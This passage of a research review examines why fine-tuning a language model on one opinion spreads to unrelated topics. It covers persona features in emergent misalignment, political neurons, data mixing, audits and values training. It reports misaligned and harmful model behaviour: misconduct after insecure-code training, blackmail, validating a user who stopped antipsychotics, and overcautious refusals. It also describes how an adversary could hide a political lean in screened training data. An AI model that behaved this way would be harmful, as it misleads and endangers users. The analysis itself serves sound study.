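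Research on emergent misalignment provides more direct evidence of a shared internal cause. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also behaves harmfully on unrelated tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looks for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper identifies the feature that most strongly pushed the original model toward misalignment. In pretraining text, that feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, it responded most to those that try to give the assistant a new character.

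*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These findings fit both the persona and co-occurrence explanations, since the models seem to have learned the character from stories in which the same kind of speaker says many different harmful things.

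*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how fine-tuning could make use of such a character. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as evil. Fine-tuning can add almost the same vector *b* to that activity whatever the question is. If

*b* = *αv*

where *v* is an existing persona vector and *α* is a number, then training has simply turned that persona up. The essay argues that training on file deletion could not plausibly teach a model malicious answers about medicine, politics and dinner invitations, so the ability to produce them must already have been there. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this, because directions taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant.

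These studies show that one internal direction can change answers on many subjects. However, they concern villainous behaviour, and fine-tuning on a defensible case for low taxes may not work through the same kind of feature. Graham and colleagues do not identify what caused the political shifts they found, but suggest using persona vectors to look for the cause.

Wu and colleagues came closer to such a test with their models trained on beliefs about the self. For five of the six beliefs, training raised the trained belief more than the others. They reasoned that a gloomy tone alone would have made all the negative beliefs more likely together. They then estimated a direction from 12 questions of the trained kind and added it to the untrained model. At best, this reproduced between 30% and 60% of the shift that training had caused on other kinds of question, so a single direction accounted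 for part of the transfer.

The persona explanation does not easily account for another of their results. The trained models changed their judgements about other people, including one who never appeared in training, about as much as their judgements about themselves. A character who feels worthless need not think everyone else is worthless, so the models may have learned something broader than a character.

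### Neurons that differ on every political topic

Zhang and colleagues looked for the link in individual neurons. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The neurons they studied are the units of the feed-forward part. Each one produces a number, its activation, at every token.

The researchers used four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and the six-topic dataset that Chen and colleagues had built. For every topic, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model. They then ran the same text through both versions and compared each neuron's activations over the tokens of the answer:

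difference score = √(average of (activation in right version − activation in left version)²)

A neuron that behaves identically in the two versions scores 0. Each topic's list contains the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons on all six lists are called "general", and the other neurons on a topic's list are called "topic-specific". General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons, and topic-specific ones about 0.65%.

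The total of 5% follows from the cutoff, so it doesn't measure how much of a model deals with politics. The overlap is more informative, because six unrelated lists of this length would share almost no neurons, but about 87% of the neurons on any one list were on all six.

But these neurons may not be specifically political. The score does not adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies, so the same highly variable neurons could top every list. Most of the selected neurons were in the last layers, where the effects of changes in earlier layers accumulate. The study did not test whether the same neurons stand out when politics is not involved, for example by comparing a formal version of a model with a chatty one. The label "topic-specific" is also loose, because it includes a neuron that appeared on five of the six lists.

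To test whether the neurons affect a model's answers, the researchers gave the same question to the starting model and a right-leaning version of it. They replaced the chosen neurons' activations in the starting model with those from the right-leaning version and let everything else run as usual. Copying activations from the general neurons moved the starting model's answers to the right across topics, while copying them from the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the topic those neurons came from.

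This is stronger evidence than the overlap, because it shows that the neurons can cause a change of stance. But the researchers copied only right-leaning activations into models that mostly leaned left. More random answers from these models would score as a shift to the right, as explained earlier, and inserting foreign activations could well make answers more random. Randomness alone does not easily explain why the topic-specific neurons affected mainly one topic, but there are far fewer of them, so they would also disrupt answers less. Copying left-leaning activations into a right-leaning version would be a better test, since randomness could not cause a shift well to the left of neutral.

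### Freezing the general neurons

If the general neurons link the topics, fine-tuning a model on one topic without changing these neurons should leave its answers on the others the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method called InhibitFT, which sets updates to the general neurons' output weights to zero and trains all other weights normally. As a control, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead.

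They measured the unwanted transfer with an error score based on how far the average stance moved on the five untrained topics:

error = √(average of (stance after training − starting stance)²)

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B after right-leaning training. Stance runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and an error of 0 means that the model's stance on other topics did not change.

| Training topic | Ordinary training | Random neurons frozen | General neurons frozen | Reduction from ordinary training |
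|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.907 | 0.433 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.717 | 0.278 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.717 | 0.439 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.691 | 0.479 | 29% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.514 | 0.396 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.505 | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues state that freezing reduces transfer by 20% on average. For this model, that figure matches the average drop in the error score, about 0.21 points, if the drop is read as a percentage. The average relative reduction is about 31% for this model and between 35% and 38% for the other three. For Llama-3.2-3B, the stated reduction of 20.3% matches neither the average drop in the paper's own results, 0.15 points, nor the relative reduction.

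Across four models and six topics, freezing the general neurons always gave a lower error than ordinary training or freezing random neurons. Individual results are less reliable, because freezing random neurons raised the error for race by 0.20, about as much as freezing the general ones lowered error on average. The 0.04 fall for science could therefore easily be chance. Freezing reportedly did not weaken the shift on the training topic.

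Even so, roughly two-thirds of the transfer remained, so the general neurons cannot be the only link. Their role is even less clear because transfer came back when the researchers used a wider cutoff and froze more neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on crime, the error was 0.433 with the 5% cutoff but 0.703 with a 25% cutoff. The original general neurons were still frozen, since the wider cutoff includes every neuron that the narrower one selected. The researchers think the wider cutoff separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely, but a more likely explanation is that training made larger changes elsewhere to fit the same right-leaning text, and that these changes also spread to other topics.

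Attention is one place where the model could link one issue to another. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could identify political leaning from a single attention unit in Llama-3.1-8B with 90% accuracy. Adjusting a quarter of the model's attention units moved its Political Compass answers in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. InhibitFT does not prevent fine-tuning from changing these units.

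Earlier layers may also link one issue to another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that training only a few early layers made an unsafe persona spread further beyond its training data than training only later ones did. A change in an early layer affects every layer after it, so the large differences that Zhang and colleagues saw near the end of the network may partly result from changes in earlier layers.

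### From political neurons to moral concerns

None of this establishes that politics and ethics share units. The best evidence on that comes from *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, in which Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models without fine-tuning them on opinions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They calculated a direction for each concern by averaging a model's internal activity over scenarios about it and subtracting the average over other scenarios.

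All five directions separated moral text from text about social conventions in every base model, though sometimes only weakly, so the concerns were already distinct after pretraining. In 68 of 70 cases, adding a direction to a model's activity moved its answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the strength of the addition.

It also changed the answer to a question about political ideology. The pattern resembled the known link in people between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. So a model can represent moral concerns separately and still have them affect its political answers. Political training could plausibly change moral answers through the same link, but the researchers did not test that direction, and a single question is a weak measure of ideology.

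Even within politics, a model may represent opinions along several directions rather than a single left-right one. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns a separate vector for each political dimension, on the grounds that the model's representations of these dimensions do not overlap.

### A few examples in the prompt

Prompting can also be used to look for existing links, because it changes no weights. If a few economics answers in the prompt change a model's answers about prisons, the starting model must already connect the two subjects. The table gives approximate averages over the ten ideological subjects in Graham and colleagues' few-shot comparison. The last two rows concern a snobbish preference for classical music and openness to all kinds of music.

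| Source of the examples | Shift after fine-tuning | Shift after prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 0.21 right | 0.01 right |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.21 left | 0.15 left |
| Classical music | 0.03 right | 0.11 left |
| Popular music | 0.15 left | 0.16 left |

The researchers conclude that prompting a model with examples shows the direction of transfer and that fine-tuning has a larger effect in the same direction. This fits the results for left-leaning economics well. With right-leaning economics, prompting moved answers to economics questions by 0.21, nearly as much as fine-tuning did (0.26), but had almost no overall effect on other subjects. With classical music, prompting moved answers in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning effect was tiny. With popular music, the two had about the same effect. Prompting is therefore useful but unreliable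 for predicting the direction of fine-tuning's effect, and it predicts the size poorly.

The gap between the two economics sets may come from GPT-4.1's starting position. The left-leaning examples agree with how it usually answers, whereas training on the right-leaning ones has to overcome that starting position on every new subject. Fine-tuning can weaken it by changing the weights.

Each prompt held only five examples, while the economics training used 200 examples four times each, so some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may come from the larger amount of material. At about 150 words per answer, all 200 examples would total about 30,000 words and fit in GPT-4.1's prompt. Testing the model with all 200 in the prompt, and fine-tuning another copy on only five, would separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the amount of material.

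Prompting sometimes has about as much effect as fine-tuning, or more. Graham and colleagues also prompted a model with ten examples from the set that Chua and colleagues had used to train GPT-4.1 to claim consciousness. Averaged over 20 attitudes, such as a wish for more power, the prompted model expressed the attitude in 27% of answers and the fine-tuned model in 32%, though the two differed widely on some individual attitudes. With an instruction to pretend to be conscious, the average was 82%. Telling a model to act out a named persona can therefore have a much larger effect than training it on that persona's answers.

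### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study has varied the apparent speaker while holding an opinion and its wording fixed. The animal charity's material would suit such a test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on identical replies condemning battery cages. For one copy, the user's messages would present the speaker as a churchgoing smallholder, and for the other, as a student activist in a large city. Training would cover only the replies, so both copies would learn to produce the same words. The researchers would then ask both copies about guns, a carbon tax and promises, without describing a speaker.

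If links run directly between opinions, the two copies should shift in the same way, but if the model infers a speaker, they should move apart, with the smallholder's copy further to the right on guns. If they didn't move apart, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have tied each speaker to the description in the prompt and stopped playing the role once the description was removed. A second version of the experiment could make the speaker recognizable in the replies, but this would change their wording.

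To test for a shared internal cause, the researchers could estimate a direction in the model's activations from the answers about hens alone, then subtract it while the trained model answers everything else. The shifts on guns and the carbon tax should shrink together if they share one cause, but some should remain if each issue has its own link to cages. The researchers could also subtract a random direction, and one taken from a pair of models that differ only in formality, to see how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

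A smallholder and a student activist may well agree that people should keep their word to a dying friend, so the model's answer to that question could stay the same even if it had inferred a speaker from the training text. To test whether a persona carries over to questions about promises, the researchers would need two speakers who agree about hens but disagree about promises.

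## What the results allow in controlling a model's opinions

Nobody has established why training on one issue changes answers on another, but a developer can still measure the change and try to influence it. The animal charity would want to limit it, so that a model trained to oppose cages still answers questions about guns and taxes as it did before. A company that builds general assistants often wants training to carry over, because it can't write examples for every situation and hopes the model will apply a few principles to the rest.

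### How little opinionated text is enough

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or about 1,000 one-sided answers about gender and sexuality, then tested it on the economy, race and immigration. Training on 100 left-leaning answers moved its scores on the economy and race close to −1, the left end of the scale, and its immigration score from roughly neutral to about −0.7. Another 400 answers moved the economy and race scores little further. Training on 100 right-leaning answers moved those two scores well to the right but barely changed the immigration score, which moved only as the training set grew. With the settings of the main experiments, training on 100 examples updates the weights about 20 times.

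Because the test prompt requested a political position, changing a model's answers in ordinary conversation may take more text.

Few companies train on opinions alone, so Chen and colleagues also mixed the 1,000 answers about gender with either 10,000 or all 52,000 of the ordinary instructions and replies in the Alpaca collection. Even in the larger mixture, where the partisan answers made up less than 2% of the data, the model's answers on the other topics moved substantially toward the same political side.

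Graham and colleagues tried the same remedy on GPT-4.1. They combined their 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks, and kept the other training settings the same.

These experiments differ in more than the proportion of ordinary text. Chen and colleagues used a small model, recognisably partisan answers and a prompt that called for a political position. Graham and colleagues used a much larger model, dry economics and questions that did not call for taking a side. The ordinary text also differed, since training on Alpaca alone moved Llama-2-7B to the left, while the practical answers had no obvious political content. Both groups, however, added ordinary examples without removing any opinionated ones.

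The table compares Graham and colleagues' copies trained on economics alone with those trained on the mixture.

| Subject | Right-leaning alone | Right-leaning mixed | Left-leaning alone | Left-leaning mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.32 right | 0.00 | 0.20 left | 0.14 left |
| Environment | 0.25 right | 0.10 right | 0.17 left | 0.14 left |
| Health and medicine | 0.17 right | 0.01 right | 0.23 left | 0.10 left |
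| Moral reasoning | 0.15 right | 0.01 right | 0.16 left | 0.06 left |
| Average of ten subjects | 0.20 right | 0.02 right | 0.20 left | 0.10 left |

Mixing halved the average leftward shift, but the shift remained significant on all ten subjects. It nearly eliminated the rightward shift, which remained significant only on the environment and science. On moral reasoning, the rightward shift disappeared and the leftward one fell by more than half. The right-leaning copy also gave less extreme replies to far-right prompts. Its average extremity score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, while the starting model scored 0.14.

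Graham and colleagues suggest that right-leaning training loses more of its effect because it works against GPT-4.1's existing lean. The ordinary examples might also have moved the model slightly left, as Alpaca did with Llama-2-7B. If they moved it by 0.04, the economics answers would account for a shift of about 0.06 in either direction, and left- and right-leaning training would no longer differ in the size of their effect. Training a copy only on the ordinary examples would test this.

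Mixing in one ordinary example for each opinionated one nearly removed the rightward shift in GPT-4.1, but Llama-2-7B still showed a substantial shift with 52 ordinary examples for each opinionated one. Developers therefore can't choose a safe proportion from these results and have to test their own mixtures. They should also check the model's answers on the training topic, because a mixture that removes the unwanted changes might weaken the intended one.

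The other ways of confining a position to one subject also work only partly. Freezing the neurons that Zhang and colleagues call general left roughly two-thirds of the transfer in place, and rewriting economics answers in an ordinary chatbot style only reduced it. A developer could put a few examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, but the position in left-leaning economics examples still spread to other subjects, so prompting needs the same tests as fine-tuning.

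### An audit before release

The charity could test for transfer before it trains anything. Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting, which takes little compute, to preview the direction of transfer and the subjects it will reach. The charity would put five of its training answers in the starting model's prompt, ask about distant subjects, and repeat this with other sets of five. In the economics and music experiments, the choice of examples made little difference to the average shifts.

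A preview that shows a change is a useful warning, but one that shows no change gives little assurance that fine-tuning will cause none. For the food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine, prompting moved GPT-4.1's health answers 0.14 toward credulity, while fine-tuning moved them nearly 0.5. Graham and colleagues also tried the preview on insecure code, which is known to cause emergent misalignment when used as training data. On a 100-point scale where lower scores mean worse conduct, the prompted model averaged 94 and the fine-tuned model 88. On the question of what the model would wish for, the scores were 98 and 66. The researchers think prompting cannot override a model's safety training, so a preview is least informative about the replies that would worry a developer most.

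The rest of the audit has to use the fine-tuned model. No developer or regulator has adopted the following procedure as a standard, but each part addresses a weakness in the published experiments.

| Part of the audit | What the charity would do | What would be a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Prompt the starting model with several sets of five training answers | Answers about guns or taxes move |
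| Balanced control | Train a copy on answers to the same questions that weigh hens' suffering against price and farmers' incomes | The main copy ends up well away from this one on untrained subjects |
| Repeat run | Train on the main set again with a different random order | The two runs disagree about which subjects changed |
| Distant questions | Ask about fur, a carbon tax, guns, promises and hobbies | Answers change beyond the subjects the charity intended |
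| Practical tasks | Ask for a chicken recipe and a plan for a broiler shed | The model refuses, or helps less well than before |

The judge should score each reply to the moral questions by whether it approves of the act, condemns it or leaves the matter open, instead of placing it on a left-right scale. The charity might ask about breaking a promise to a dying friend, lying to spare someone's feelings and keeping a lost wallet, each in several wordings. The prompts should resemble what users type and ask for a position only when users would.

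If the charity tests 20 subjects at the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect about one false alarm, so it should repeat any surprising result with new questions. Detecting rare replies takes much larger samples. A model that gives an extreme reply 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 300 attempts (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 acceptable replies would be reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1% on prompts of that kind. Twenty replies would almost certainly reveal a rate like the 25% that Graham and colleagues found on far-right prompts after training on right-leaning think-tank text.

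The charity should audit the version it intends to release, because later training can change the effect. For example, ordinary instruction tuning removed the advantage of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal documents. Even a careful audit covers only the subjects someone thought to include, so Graham and colleagues propose automating the search for unexpected changes.

### Training on the reasons behind a principle

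A developer may instead want a value to affect situations that the training text never describes. Anthropic's experiments with ethical explanations are some of the best evidence that this can work. Kutasov and colleagues obtained the same improvement from about 3 million tokens of advice to users as from about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

The advice addresses difficult situations that Claude invented, one for each section of its constitution. In one, a user needs help settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The model was therefore trained on principles applied to many different problems, and this variety may have helped it as much as the explanations did.

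Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on their documents about the constitution and their stories about admirable AI systems after pretraining and before the first training on conversations. The stories described both what a character did and how it decided to do it. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers believe it mattered that many of the stories showed psychologically healthy behaviour, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have been enough.

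Kutasov and colleagues also turned each set of documents into questions and answers. Models trained on the documents learned the content of the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the questions and answers, but the two formats differed less on open questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model treats documents as a source of facts, whereas conversations containing unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

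Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which suggests that they did more than memorise it. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the assistant's stated views didn't fully match those of the character described in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare these documents with ones that state the same rules without explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

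### Placing the values earlier

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether values spread further when a model is trained on them from the start of pretraining. They had a language model read part of a web document and write a short first-person reflection on it, citing relevant articles of a constitution. They inserted these reflections, which averaged 53 tokens, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless, so the model being trained didn't learn to comment only on harmful material.

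The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another on the same reflections only near the end, and a third on none. All three were then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, written in the voice of the reflections.

Minder and colleagues tested the models on two-choice moral dilemmas that the training did not target. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or keep the drug available to patients. The model with early reflections chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model with none. Late reflections brought no improvement. The model with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, whereas the others put learning and creativity first.

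The experiment provides evidence about ethics rather than party politics, and its comparison of early and late placement is unusually well controlled because both models learned from the same tokens. It provides weaker evidence of transfer from one moral subject to another, because the reflections covered tens of millions of documents and the model had been trained to apply the constitution to almost every kind of subject. The researchers also measured the probability of each option instead of having the models write answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse.

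Most of the benefit on the dilemmas depended on later training and did not appear when the researchers replaced the matching conversations with ordinary ones. In another test, they removed every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without reflections never did. A principle learned in pretraining can therefore carry over to the assistant even when its training conversations don't mention it, but not reliably.

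Further training weakened the values too. After 60,000 examples about chemistry, all the models did worse on the dilemmas, although those with early reflections still did better than the others. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data recovered most of the loss. A developer that wants a value to last may need to include a small amount of relevant material in every later stage of training.

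Early placement beat late placement on the dilemmas by about 4 points in a smaller model, trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to predict the effect in a leading commercial model. Minder and colleagues conclude that later training cannot give a model values that were absent from pretraining. The political experiments are compatible with this, since web text already contains the outlooks that fine-tuning brought out. But they also show that a few hundred examples can change which outlook the assistant expresses.

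OpenAI found no consistent difference on distant tests between models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. This might be partly because its researchers added the documents, about 340 million tokens, after pretraining, and they suggest trying to add them earlier. But Anthropic also added its documents after pretraining and saw large improvements, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's researchers also suggest using documents that teach a model's specification or show the model reasoning about how to comply, which are more like the documents Anthropic used.

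Values can also spread through reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in fields outside the training scenarios. The improvements persisted when users tried to undermine them.

### What developers say they do

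Anthropic already trains for this kind of transfer. Kutasov and colleagues say the company has applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The company trains the models first on documents about the constitution, then on conversations with good answers to difficult questions, and then with reinforcement learning in varied situations. The researchers caution that these methods can't replace well-designed rewards and that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

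In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The company is exploring training methods that teach models why the principles matter. It also concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

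OpenAI does not want its models to pursue these values regardless of instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. If a value spread so strongly that the model overrode a user's reasonable request, the model would fail OpenAI's own standard.

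The choice of examples could limit what such training achieves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach what the document requires in hard cases. If several principles lead to the same reply, a model can learn the reply without learning which principle takes priority. Examples in which honesty and care lead to different replies would teach more about priority, although people would also disagree more about the right answer.

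### Whether predictable transfer is welcome

Supporters of principle-based training can point out that training a model only on particular cases is also risky, because the model still has to act in new ones. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude 4's misconduct came largely from gaps in its safety training. A short list of principles is also easier for the public to examine than millions of training examples. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing principles serves that purpose only if training makes the model follow them in cases nobody wrote down.

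The objection is that whoever chooses the training text also influences answers on subjects they never considered, which can happen even to a business with no political aim. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of a model on supplement advertisements, and it produced a supportive reply to a user who described delusions of grandeur and had stopped taking antipsychotic medication. Another copy, trained on right-leaning business finance, produced the claim that many things labelled antisemitic are only criticisms of powerful Jews. A company that tested these models only on vitamins and bond issues would have found neither problem.

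Someone could also use the effect deliberately to give a model a political lean. Moderation systems check the training text for prohibited content, but a lean can come from a pattern across examples that are each acceptable. Every dataset that Graham and colleagues trained on passed OpenAI's screening, including the one with false food-safety advice.

Reading a sample of the data is not a dependable safeguard either. In Chen and colleagues' larger mixture, about one example in 53 was partisan. A reviewer who read 100 random examples would have about a 15% chance of seeing no partisan ones, and otherwise would probably see only one or two. Each would look like an ordinary opinion about gender, with nothing to suggest an effect on answers about the economy.

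The usefulness of transfer depends on how well a developer can predict it, and current methods predict it poorly. Training on the same economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's opinions much more than Gemma's, and written descriptions of values barely helped predict which ones would change together. An unwanted change, however, can do harm even if nobody could have predicted where it would appear. For now, this favours using broad principles only where a developer can test the results widely, and treating every fine-tuned copy as a new model whose other opinions may have changed.

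Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service are well placed to do some of this testing. They could ask each customer's model a fixed set of questions on subjects far from the training text, before and after training, and report any large changes to the customer. This would help a business that had changed its model by accident, but it would do less to stop a determined adversary, who could look for training text that changes answers only on subjects outside the test. The provider would therefore need to vary its questions and keep some of them private.
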